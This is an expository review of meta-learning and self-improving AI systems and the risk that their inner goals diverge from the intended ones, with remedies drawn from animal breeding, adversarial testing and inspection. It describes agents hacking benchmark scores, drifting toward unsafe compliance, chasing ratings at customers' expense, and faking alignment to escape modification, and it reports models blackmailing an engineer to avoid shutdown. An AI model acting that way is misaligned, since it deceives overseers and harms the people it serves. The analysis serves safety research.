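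As with the bad partner, behaviour alone would not show whether the network is pursuing the lamp or using it as evidence of a payout. Probes could help by showing whether the network's memory contains a correct estimate of each arm's payout. If it does, and the network still pulls the lamp arm, the fault probably lies in its objective. If it doesn't, the fault may lie in how it learns. The researchers would have to fit these probes on lifetimes in which the lamp and the payout don't coincide. In the training tasks they always do, so a probe fitted there could be detecting either one.

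They would then need to overwrite the estimates and see whether the choices changed, using random changes of the same size as a control, as in the Sokoban experiments. An untrained network would be a second control, because the bandit results show how easily its states can be made to match something. They would also need several training runs, because both objectives earn the same reward in training and different runs may end up with different objectives.

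Researchers could next vary the outer loop by letting the lamp mislead in 0, 2 or 10 per cent of training lifetimes and changing how long each lifetime lasts. If the outer loop also designs the learning signal, they would have to score every test lifetime by both that signal and the outer criterion. Otherwise they could not distinguish a learner that pursues a faulty reward from one that learned the wrong goal from a good reward.

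## Nested search in large systems, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have run nested searches on a far larger scale than in the bandit and Sokoban experiments. Clune's three pillars have mostly developed in separate systems. DeepMind's AdA learns from billions of generated tasks, DiscoRL searches for a learning algorithm, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software around a language model. The systems differ in what the outer loop changes, what it scores, and how much a learner does between outer steps. As a result, they also differ in where the learner's objective could be located.

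### An agent that adapts within minutes

AdA (Adaptive Agent) is a much larger relative of RL², and Hoppmann and Scholz treat it as a high point of the research that RL² began. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained it in a simulated 3D world of coloured objects (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Each task combines a terrain, a goal and some rules about what objects do. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. In some tasks the rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by trial and error. It receives reward only when the goal is satisfied.

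In training, a lifetime consists of one to six trials of the same task. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or at most 300 agent steps. The world then resets, but the agent's memory carries over until the task changes. The longest training lifetime is therefore 1,800 steps, or four minutes. As in RL², everything the agent learns about a task during a lifetime is in its memory. The outer loop adjusts the weights, over 100 billion steps for the main single-agent version.

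The outer loop also chooses the tasks. The team generated 25 billion in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Most random tasks are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn much from, so the program keeps an archive of those on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. It estimates this shortfall from the last trial, after the agent has had time to adapt. This method is close to Clune's suggestion of keeping environments the agent can still learn from, and it worked much better than choosing tasks at random. But the program can only choose from tasks made by a human-designed generator, so it isn't open-ended in Clune's sense.

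AdA did better with more trials on over 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks. In one hand-made task, combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear. AdA tried different combinations until it found the right one, then repeated it more efficiently in later trials. With eight trials, it did nearly as well as a version trained further on the test tasks.

The team also compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved from trial to trial, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly. The players reported lag in the game, so comparing rates of improvement is better than comparing scores. AdA failed a few tasks that the humans solved. In one of them, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which AdA's training tasks very rarely required.

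Plain recurrent networks, the kind used in RL², could not adapt in this world. The agent needed attention layers, which give it direct access to earlier steps. A transformer did best, and a recurrent network with attention added did almost as well. For its first four billion steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent the team had trained earlier. Some of AdA's habits may come from this teacher rather than from its own reward, much as POET's walkers kept habits from their ancestors' courses.

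### What a stated goal leaves open

AdA receives its goal as an input, in a simple coded language, along with its last action and last reward. Because the goals keep changing, AdA has to use the stated goal to score well. This rules out many of the proxies from earlier experiments. An agent that always ran to the same corner, like the one trained to find cheese, would fail most of the games.

However, the stated goal may not be the agent's own objective. AdA's weights determine how it uses the statement, and in training the statement always matched the reward. AdA might pursue whatever the statement describes, or it might pursue reward and use the statement as a clue to how to get it. Either objective would earn the same score on the 1,000 test tasks, because the statement matched the reward there too.

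Researchers could try to separate these possibilities by stating one goal and rewarding another. An agent that switched to the rewarded goal after a few trials would be pursuing reward. But an agent that kept to the stated goal might still be pursuing reward, assuming that the stated goal is always the rewarded one because it had never seen the two differ. The behaviour of the agent that followed a bad partner around the coloured spheres was ambiguous in the same way.

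The statement also describes only part of what the agent does. The world resets after every trial, so if AdA destroys an object it needs, it loses at most the rest of that trial. Training therefore favours bold experiments early in a lifetime. In a world that does not reset, the same habit could do lasting damage even if the agent pursued exactly the goal it was given.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

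AdA's inner learning happens in its memory. In DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, the inner loop changes an agent's weights in the ordinary way, but the outer loop discovers the rule for changing them. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) represent this rule as a neural network, the meta-network. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, an independent follow-up, calls it a teacher and gives a plain account of what it does:

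1. An agent plays for a while and records its actions, its rewards and its own predictions.
2. The meta-network reads this record and produces targets: the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have had.
3. The agent adjusts its weights so that its outputs move towards these targets.
4. The program estimates how much reward the updated agent now earns. It then works backwards through the agent's updates to find which change to the meta-network would have led to more.

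In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are roughly

$$\phi_i'=\phi_i-\alpha\,\nabla_{\phi_i}D\big(\hat y_{\theta},\,y_{\phi_i}\big),\qquad \theta'=\theta+\beta\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i(\phi_i')$$

Agent $i$ has weights $\phi_i$ and outputs $y_{\phi_i}$. The meta-network has weights $\theta$ and produces the targets $\hat y_\theta$, and $D$ measures how far the outputs are from the targets. $J_i$ is the reward agent $i$ earns in its own environment after the update, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the step sizes. The second formula averages over the whole population, so the rule has to work for many agents in different games.

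An example shows how a bad rule can become a good one. Suppose an agent pulls one of two arms with probability 0.5, and that arm always gives a reward of 1 while the other always gives 0. After a reward of 1, the rule sets a target $\theta$ above the current probability, and the agent moves halfway to it. A randomly chosen rule might have $\theta=-0.2$, which lowers the agent's probability of pulling the good arm to 0.4. Raising $\theta$ by 0.1 would have raised that probability, and hence the average reward, by 0.05. The gradient is therefore 0.5, and a step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to 0.3. If the next agent also starts at 0.5, a reward of 1 then raises its probability to 0.65.

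Gaspard reports that DiscoRL's agents lived for between 20 million and 200 million steps before new ones replaced them, compared with 75,000 steps for Singh and colleagues' agents. But the outer loop doesn't need a full lifetime, because it can calculate a gradient from a short run of updates. That largely avoids the limit Byrnes described, that every candidate has to finish learning before it provides any information for selection. Relying on short runs may also favour rules that bring quick gains over rules that pay off late in a lifetime.

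Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games. They then added those collections to the training games to discover a second version, Disco103. They also used both versions to train agents on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games that were not used to discover either version. DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the best existing algorithms across these benchmarks. It also worked for agents with far more parameters than those used to discover it, and it improved as the number and variety of training games grew. According to Gaspard, discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

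### Random games as training material

Gaspard asked whether the training games need human designers. GREMLIN starts from a random meta-network and trains it on 16 games that are random neural networks. Half of the reward in each game depends on matching a random strategy and the other half on a random score for the resulting situation. Gaspard first screened out any games that a standard algorithm could not learn.

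The resulting rule trained agents better than the untrained rule did on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed. The table shows average scores on those six after four million steps, where higher is better. DQN is a standard algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
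| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beats DQN on only two of the six games. This is not a fair test of DeepMind's results, because Gaspard used small networks that received a short list of numbers instead of images, and trained them for far fewer steps. GREMLIN's own search was also small, using 225 million agent steps, about 150 times fewer than the search that found the best version of Disco57.

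The random games lasted 128 steps and gave reward at every step, so they did not cover tasks like Acrobot, where the agent has to build up momentum before it can reach its goal. After 500,000 steps in Acrobot, agents trained with the GREMLIN rule almost never reached the goal, but by four million steps four out of five had learned to. Gaspard does not know whether more varied games or just more training would fix this weakness.

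### Predictions without a fixed meaning

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent predicts quantities its designers defined, such as future reward. DiscoRL's agents also produce a list of numbers that had no defined meaning when the search began. The meta-network sets targets for these numbers and takes them as input when it sets later targets, so the outer loop can use them for anything that helps agents learn.

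Oh and colleagues had to study the finished rule to learn what its predictions represented. They found that the predictions carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards and how varied the agent's choices would be. These correlations partly describe the predictions but don't define them as an equation would.

In most two-loop systems, the learning signal is easier to read than the agent. Singh and colleagues, for example, could print their best reward function as a short table, which showed that it penalised thirst. In DiscoRL the signal comes from the weights of a neural network, so it is about as hard to read as the agent, and researchers have to infer from experiments whether there is a criterion–signal gap.

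A large gap seems unlikely. A rule that trained agents to pursue a fixed goal regardless of reward would do badly across 103 different games. GREMLIN's rule also helped agents in games whose rewards differed quite a lot from the random ones it learned from, which suggests that such rules mostly train agents to seek whatever brings reward.

But smaller biases could survive. Suppose a rule pushes agents towards more varied actions, which raises scores by 4 per cent in 90 games and lowers them by 10 per cent in the other 13. The average score still rises by about 2.2 per cent, so the outer loop would keep the push unless it learned to limit it to the games where it helps. In the other 13 games, the rule would steer agents away from the reward.

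Pope's condition that the inner loop run without supervision doesn't hold during the search, because the outer loop keeps adjusting the rule. It comes closer to holding afterwards, because DeepMind released Disco103 with fixed weights, and other people can use it to train any kind of agent without further correction to the rule.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested the Disco103 learning rule with a partner that learns at the same time, a setting its training games had not covered. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when the trained Disco103 agent was paired with the original, untrained version of its partner, it scored 0.12 lower than it had before training. The partner's learning had masked the agent's decline. The rule did well in a cooking game, where its agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, against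 2.99 for agents trained with a standard method. Good results in single-player games evidently don't predict how such a rule will perform among other learners.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a meta-network that is trained over many lifetimes of repeated two-player games and then frozen. Opponent shaping means learning in a way that influences how the other player learns, so the outer loop can favour update rules that work by changing other agents. The program applies the rule a second time with the names of the two actions swapped and averages the results, so the rule can't favour an action because of its name.

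### Language models that rewrite their own tools

The third kind of system starts with a language model that already has broad abilities. The outer loop leaves the model's weights unchanged and edits the software around it, including its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

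An early example is Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), from 2024. A language model acting as a "meta-agent" writes new agents as code, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write the next ones. The meta-agent itself stays the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction by letting each agent edit its own code. Clune was one of the two senior researchers on that paper.

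The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
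2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The main run produced 80 agents in about two weeks. The best agent could view and change small parts of a file, while the first could only overwrite whole files. It also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would not have found it.

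| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench, with the model used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with an agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with an agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

SWE-bench tasks are repairs to real Python software, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. The gains carried over to other models and to the other benchmark, so the new code is generally useful and doesn't just exploit quirks of one test. When Zhang and colleagues ran the search with a fixed meta-agent, as in ADAS, improvement soon slowed. The search also did worse without the archive.

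The design relies on the assumption that agents that do better on the benchmark are also better at improving themselves. This is plausible because both tasks involve programming, but the benchmark measures nothing else. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could make misalignment worse from one generation to the next. They ran all agents in isolated environments, recorded every change and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. In a side experiment, however, they report that one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. The criterion itself was faulty, so even an agent that pursued it faithfully would have failed.

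### Dispositions that selection did not create

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection supplies little information. Choosing the best of 80 agents supplies just over six bits. Choosing each parent from an archive that grows to at most 80 agents supplies at most about 400 bits over the whole run, even if the scores alone determined every choice. That is about 50 characters of plain text. The records that each parent reads contain much more information, but the language model interprets them and writes the new code.

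Most of an evolved agent's dispositions must therefore come from the model's original training. These include its knowledge of good programming tools and its tendency to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or take shortcuts. Every agent in the archive starts with the same tendencies, which the outer loop can bring out or suppress by changing the harness.

| System | What the outer loop changes | What it scores | What the learner does between outer steps | Where an objective could sit |
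|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdA | Network weights and choice of tasks | Reward on the chosen tasks | Learns in memory for up to 1,800 steps | In the stated goal and the weights that interpret it |
| DiscoRL | The learning rule | Agents' reward in the training games | Updates its own weights | In each agent's weights, under the rule's influence |
| ADAS | Agents' code | Benchmark score | Attempts the benchmark tasks | In the instructions, the code and the pretrained model |
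| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents' code, including what they use to edit it | Benchmark score | Attempts the tasks, then writes a new agent | In the instructions, the code and the pretrained model |

This makes the evolution analogy a poor fit for the last two systems. Natural selection built human drives from nothing, over an enormous number of generations. In these systems, a separate training process shapes the model's goals before the search begins. Pope also thinks the human jump happened because learning was lost at death, but here new agents inherit all the code their parents improved.

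The tests with other models suggest a way to find the source of a disposition. Zhang and colleagues kept the evolved code and replaced the model, which changed the SWE-bench score from 33.0 to 59.5 per cent. Researchers could repeat this swap and measure, for example, how often the agent misreports its results. If the agent kept misreporting with a new model, selection probably put the habit in the code or at least kept it there. If it stopped, the original model's training would more likely be the cause.

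### Successors that edit the search itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed, human-designed rules to choose parents and maintain its archive. Several later systems change other parts of the loop. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

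The Huxley-Gödel Machine's criterion can favour an agent that scores badly but whose descendants score very well. It rewards effects beyond the agent's own run, a little like inclusive fitness. In a system that also trained the model's weights, such a criterion might encourage goals that extend beyond the next modification, which is one of the conditions for deceptive alignment. The criterion has much less ability to shape goals if the search only edits code around a fixed model.

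The HyperAgents system, which Clune helped to create, goes further by allowing edits to the procedure that makes the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups it with an earlier system, Gödel Agent, because both allow such edits, and reports that this brought gains in several kinds of task.

Seong and colleagues at the company Sylph.AI proposed a similar system but had not yet published experiments with it. In their inner loop, one agent attempts a task, a second evaluates the attempt, and a third improves the first agent's harness. The outer loop runs this process on many tasks and edits the whole arrangement. They explicitly described it as meta-learning, with the harness taking the place of the weights.

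Their list of editable parts includes the evaluator's instructions and the scoring function, so the outer loop can again rewrite the score it uses for selection. As written, it ranks each arrangement by the scores from that arrangement's own evaluator. Suppose a strict evaluator correctly passes 6 out of 10 attempts, while a lenient one passes all 10. The arrangement with the lenient evaluator gets the higher average and wins, although its agents are no better.

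### Drift in self-evolving agents

Even when nobody tampers with the score, a search for better performance can change behaviour that the score doesn't measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested agents that improved themselves by training on their own data, storing experience, making tools or rearranging their workflow.

In the first group, language models invented programming problems and learned by solving them. All the models became less safe on standard tests, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues followed two models over 200 training steps and found that their safety declined gradually. An agent trained to operate a computer also no longer reliably refused harmful instructions, and it began clicking links to fraudulent websites it had previously avoided.

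This resembles shielding in Ackley and Littman's world, where selection didn't maintain goals that no longer affected survival. The new training on programming problems doesn't reward the model for refusing harmful requests, so nothing in it maintains that habit. The model could lose the habit as a side effect of changes to weights that several skills share, without having acquired a harmful goal.

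A coding agent worked through a benchmark three times and wrote down strategies that had helped, with no change to its weights. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests to write harmful code. With its notes in the prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. When instructed to treat the notes only as references, it refused 66.9 per cent.

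It is unclear how much of this drop came from the content of the notes. A long text about solving programming problems might lead the model to treat any request as one more problem to solve. A comparison with equally long notes from another source would help separate the two explanations. In either case, the model itself had not changed, so a change in its context was enough to cause the drop.

Another experiment comes closer to showing a learner with a wrong goal. Shao and colleagues gave language models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the rating each action had received. Leading models then often chose actions that had earned high ratings, even when those actions harmed the customer or the company. Several did so in more than 60 per cent of cases, whereas none did without the records. In a simulation of 100 rounds, a customer-service agent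 behaved well until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was offering unjustified refunds.

The refund agent had learned a proxy within its lifetime because its learning signal was the rating, while the criterion that mattered was the company's interest. Given this criterion–signal gap, more experience with the same ratings would probably strengthen the mistake, as more experience did for the forager with a sweet tooth.

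The results for tools are weaker evidence of drift because there is no earlier, safer state to compare them with. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of test cases on average, and even the best model rejected only 7.3 per cent of outside software that contained hidden malicious code. When Shao and colleagues told the same model to check for safety first, it rejected 69 per cent, so it apparently could recognise many of the dangers but had not looked for them.

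A change of workflow can cause drift without any change in the model or its experience. In one case, a search program ran for 20 rounds to find the best way to arrange calls to a language model on programming tasks. It selected a workflow in which the model makes three separate attempts, then combines them or chooses among them. Under this workflow, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent.

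The system may refuse so rarely because it does so only when all three attempts refuse. If each attempt independently refuses with probability 0.363, and the final step always picks an answer over a refusal, the system refuses with probability $0.363^3$, or 4.8 per cent, close to what Shao and colleagues measured. By the same reasoning, the system would produce working harmful code for about 90 per cent of requests, but the measured figure was 83.1 per cent, so the final step did not always pick the most harmful answer.

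The Darwin Gödel Machine also developed the strategy of making several attempts and choosing the best. This improves its programming, and nobody reading the code would find a harmful goal in it. A safety test of the model alone would not have revealed the problem either, because the model was as likely as before to refuse on any single attempt.

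## Attempts to shape the outer loop so that inner goals match

Shao and colleagues' agents became less safe partly because the search did not score safety. The obvious remedy is to score safety too, and more generally to select learners for what they pursue as well as what they achieve. Animal breeders have long done something like this, and their success is the best argument against pessimism based on human evolution.

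### Breeding for temperament

Natural selection could not favour people who cared about genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept. Breeders, however, can select for temperament directly. Someone who wants gentle dogs keeps the pups that behave gently, so disposition is part of the outer criterion from the start. On this view, human evolution shows what happens when motives are not selected for, but it is much weaker evidence about a search whose designers pay attention to them.

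The best-known test began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness, using 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the results in 1999. Experimenters offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, graded its reaction, and let only about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females breed. Foxes in the top grade sought human contact and licked people as dogs do. They made up 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations.

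Breeding tame foxes took surprisingly little selection. Choosing the best 5 per cent of males supplies at most 4.3 bits of information, and choosing the best 20 per cent of females at most 2.3 bits, for an average of 3.3 bits per generation. Over thirty generations that adds up to about 100 bits, which is tiny compared with a fox's genome. This was enough because the foxes already differed in how fearful and sociable they were, so selection only had to shift existing dispositions.

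In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes descended from animals that Canadian farmers had bred in captivity for decades, some of them already tame. They mainly disputed the claim that selecting for tameness alone also produced spotted coats and other features of domestic animals. Their criticism doesn't refute the rise in tameness, but that rise doesn't show how long it would take to tame a wild fox.

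Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that AI training is more like breeding than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks that if humans had been bred for friendliness and for accepting correction, they would quite likely have those traits across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding carefully, he thinks it might not break down until human abilities were far beyond today's.

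Breeders select for behaviour, but several motives can produce the same behaviour. A fox may approach a hand because it likes people, because it fears nothing, or because it expects food. Foxes don't know that the hand is a test, but humans in a breeding programme would soon find out that they were being tested. Some might then act friendly in order to have children, which would be a form of deceptive alignment. Christiano's careful breeders would have to detect this deception, which would become harder as their subjects became cleverer.

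Ecoffet and colleagues cite dogs and tame foxes as evidence that people can reshape the products of an open-ended search afterwards. But they also note that an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and that cane toads released in Australia devastated wildlife without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders graded every animal and decided which ones reproduced, whereas nobody controlled the toads after their release. An AI-GA in which agents compete and reproduce on their own, as in Ackley and Littman's world, would be more like the release of the toads than the breeding of the foxes.

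People could also do some of the selecting during the search, or breed the resulting agents further once it ends, but this would take a lot of time. If a person spent one minute on each of the 54,000 reward functions in Singh and colleagues' box experiment, it would take 900 hours. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict human preferences could do much of this selection. The search would then favour agents that the model rates highly, so any mistake in the model would become part of the outer criterion.

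### Environments that separate a goal from its proxies

Designers can also vary the training environments so that proxies stop working, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in some CoinRun levels. Hubinger and colleagues say that, in general, this requires a situation for every wrong objective that the search can reach more easily than the right one. In that situation, the two objectives must disagree and the agent must do better by following the right one. They suggest choosing such situations adversarially, by looking for the ones most likely to make the agent fail.

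They also warn that the task gets exponentially harder as the right objective becomes more complicated. Suppose the search reaches shorter objectives first and the right objective is 20 bits long. It has about a million shorter rivals, so a designer who needed a separate environment to rule out each one would need about a million environments. But one environment can rule out many rivals at once. If each new environment ruled out a random fifth of the remaining rivals, 62 environments would reduce a million to about one, and the number of environments needed would grow in proportion to the length of the objective. The difficulty therefore depends on how many wrong objectives a typical environment rules out, which nobody has measured for a complicated goal.

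An AI-GA already generates environments, so it could search for ones that separate the intended goal from a proxy, but it would need a different rule for choosing them. POET keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and AdA's training favours tasks on which the agent can still improve. Neither rule selects for such environments. A designer could instead train several learners that score equally well and keep the environments in which they behave differently. This would not reveal a wrong objective that all the learners shared.

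Each new environment also needs a correct scoring rule. This is easy to write when the task is to reach a coin in a platform game, but harder for a task such as advising a customer, where a program may have to generate the rule along with the task. If the rule rewards the proxy, training on more varied environments reinforces the wrong goal.

Training in simulation has another limit, because every simulated environment may share the same errors. Ecoffet and colleagues propose training agents in a rough simulation and testing them in a more accurate one, which stands in for the real world. With POET, this could be as simple as changing some physical constants. They also suggest stopping a search midway, making several copies and letting each continue with different random choices. If the copies produced very different agents, a safe result from one run would be weak evidence about the next.

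### What forty tests can establish

Suppose 1 per cent of candidate learners have the right objective. The others do equally well in training, but each test environment exposes a wrong objective with probability 0.2, independently of the other tests. The outer loop discards every candidate that a test exposes. After $n$ tests, the share of survivors with the right objective is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.8^{n}}$$

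If another 1 per cent of candidates have a wrong objective that makes no difference in any test, they survive along with the candidates that have the right one.

| Tests | Right objective, if tests can expose every wrong one | Right objective, if 1% are wrong but never exposed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| 40 | 98.7% | 49.7% |

In the first case, which illustrates the breeder's argument, 40 modest tests make a rare objective nearly certain. In the second case, the share can never pass 50 per cent. The survivors' test results look the same in both cases, so the designer can't tell from perfect scores which case applies.

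A wrong objective can cause problems even if tests can detect it. If each test exposed it with probability 0.001, it would take about 693 tests to remove half of the candidates that have it.

The tests also have to be independent. Twenty tests that differ only in the colour of the berries may expose exactly the same foragers. Together they would then raise the share of right objectives only as much as one test does, from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

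Selection also can't find a candidate that the search never proposes. If each of 100 candidates independently has a 1 per cent chance of having the right objective, there is a 37 per cent chance that none does. In that case, the tests would remove most of the candidates, and any survivors would have faults that the tests missed. The fox breeders avoided this problem because their first foxes already varied in tameness. In a search that starts from random networks, selection may have nothing like honesty or concern for people to favour.

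### Fixing parts of the learner by hand

Designers can limit the ways the search can produce wrong objectives, instead of testing for them. They could write the learning signal themselves and let the outer loop search only over architectures and update rules. Using the outer criterion as the signal closes the criterion–signal gap. The forager could then not acquire a reward for sweetness, though a forager rewarded for energy could still learn to chase red things.

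It may also make learning much slower. As the optimal reward problem showed, a limited learner often does better with a reward that differs from the criterion, such as one that penalises thirst. One compromise is a known technique called potential-based reward shaping. The designers fix the main reward, and the outer loop may add only hints of the form

$$\text{hint}=\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

$\Phi$ gives each situation a value, $s$ is the current situation and $s'$ is the next. If being thirsty has the value −4 and not being thirsty 0, drinking adds 4 to the reward and becoming thirsty again subtracts 4. Over a lifetime, the hints add up to the value of the last situation minus the value of the first. An agent therefore can't gain from the hints by returning to the same situation again and again, and a hint for sweetness couldn't make a lifetime of eating sweetener worthwhile. But this protects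 only against distorted hints. The designers still have to get the main reward right, and the agent may still learn a different goal from it.

Another option is to write the planning procedure by hand. In Hubinger and colleagues' version, the network supplies only the objective, for example by predicting reward, and the hand-written search chooses the actions. Training scores the network on whether its predictions are correct, so it gets no credit for a wrong prediction that happens to lead to good behaviour.

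In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives when the lamp lights. An agent could aim for either the button press or the lit lamp and earn the same reward. A network that predicts reward must also get the timing right, so it can't simply predict reward at the moment of the press. But it could still learn to predict reward ten seconds after a press, which fits the training data and would fail if the bulb burned out. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is still underdetermined outside its training data. A strong planner also makes any prediction error more harmful, because it searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

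Designers can discourage inner search with a time penalty, which lowers a learner's score for each step of computation. Hubinger and colleagues note that the penalty also favours proxies in any inner search that does develop. Suppose one forager works out the energy content of its food and scores 100 in every lifetime. Another follows sweetness and averages 98, because sweetener replaces the berries in 2 per cent of lifetimes. Without the penalty, selection favours the first forager. If its reasoning takes 25 extra steps, a penalty of 0.1 per step lowers its score to 97.5, and selection favours the one that follows sweetness.

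Hubinger and colleagues also suggest keeping each system's task narrow, since varied tasks favour inner search. Many specialised systems might together do what one general system could. Narrowing tasks is nearly the opposite of Clune's third pillar, whose goal is endless variety. Combining safe parts can also produce an unsafe whole, as when a workflow with three separate attempts made a language model far less likely to refuse harmful requests.

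All these remedies give up some of the learning an AI-GA is meant to do. Clune argues that learned parts eventually beat hand-designed ones, so a developer who keeps the reward and the planner fixed may fall behind one who lets them be learned. This is a reason to expect pressure against such limits, though it doesn't show that they fail.

### Inspecting the learner

Training usually selects networks by their outputs, and any selection on their internals is coarse, such as a penalty on large weights. Hubinger and colleagues suggest selecting on much more detailed internal properties, for instance with a meta-learner trained to prevent pseudo-alignment. In an extreme version, the base optimizer would prove facts about a learner before accepting it.

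An inspector could find objectives that no behavioural test exposes, but it would have to be better at finding problems than the learner is at hiding them. Developers might need another optimizer to train such an inspector, and would then have to ask whether the inspector's own objective was right. Hubinger and colleagues mention a method called iterated distillation and amplification as a possible way out of this regress, but don't claim that it works.

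Open-ended search makes inspection even harder because it can invent new architectures. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the task to neuroscience, which has not yet reverse-engineered the human brain. Researchers design most of their tools for particular kinds of network and often have to interpret the results by hand. Several groups spent years studying the Sokoban network, even though it was small and its memory had the same layout as the game board. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore want methods that can analyse an unfamiliar architecture automatically.

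The benefit of an imperfect inspector also depends on how developers use it. In the selection example, suppose an inspector recognises 95 per cent of wrong objectives and never rejects a right one. A single inspection raises the share of right objectives from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, as much as 13 or 14 behavioural tests would. Repeating the inspection might achieve nothing, because the same inspector would probably miss the same learners. If the outer loop then breeds from the survivors, it also passes on whatever hid their faults from the inspector.

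Developers could avoid this by using the inspector only for audits, not for selection. If an audit gave a bad result, they would stop and look for the cause. But if they just restarted the search until a learner passed the audit, they would still be selecting on it, only more slowly.

Some faults arise because a learner understands the selection process, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest limiting its access to information about the base objective. They doubt how far this can go, because an advanced system may need data that reveal the same information. The system might also work out why it receives particular tasks, or notice that it seems well designed for a certain goal.

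### Checks during and between lifetimes

A long lifetime lets a learner move far from the goals it had when the outer loop last scored it. Shorter lifetimes with checks between them limit that movement. They also address Pope's condition that the inner loop runs without supervision, and reduce what *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* calls slack.

Short lifetimes can also weaken an inner search by more often clearing the memory that supports it. But Shah and colleagues' agents learned to overvalue shields because their 25-step episodes ended too early. A better design might keep lifetimes long and add checks partway through. The learner would still meet the later situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy, and developers could correct it before the end.

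Checks that never stop would also weaken the motive for deceptive alignment, since a deceptive agent has to expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues note that this may not be enough, because an agent that sees some way to escape modification can wait for the chance even if training has no planned end.

A check is useful only if it happens before serious harm, but a search normally has to run a learner to detect that it is dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search could reach good solutions without trying catastrophic ones, such as a robot controller that wrecks the robot. As a first benchmark, they propose looking for as many different behaviours as possible without driving into a wall. Success on this benchmark would still be far from detecting that a learner's goal is about to change.

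### What training language models has taught

There is little direct evidence on these remedies in two-loop systems. Developers have more experience shaping the behaviour of large language models, whose training is mostly single-loop. In 2025 Anthropic reported that leading models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to prevent this.

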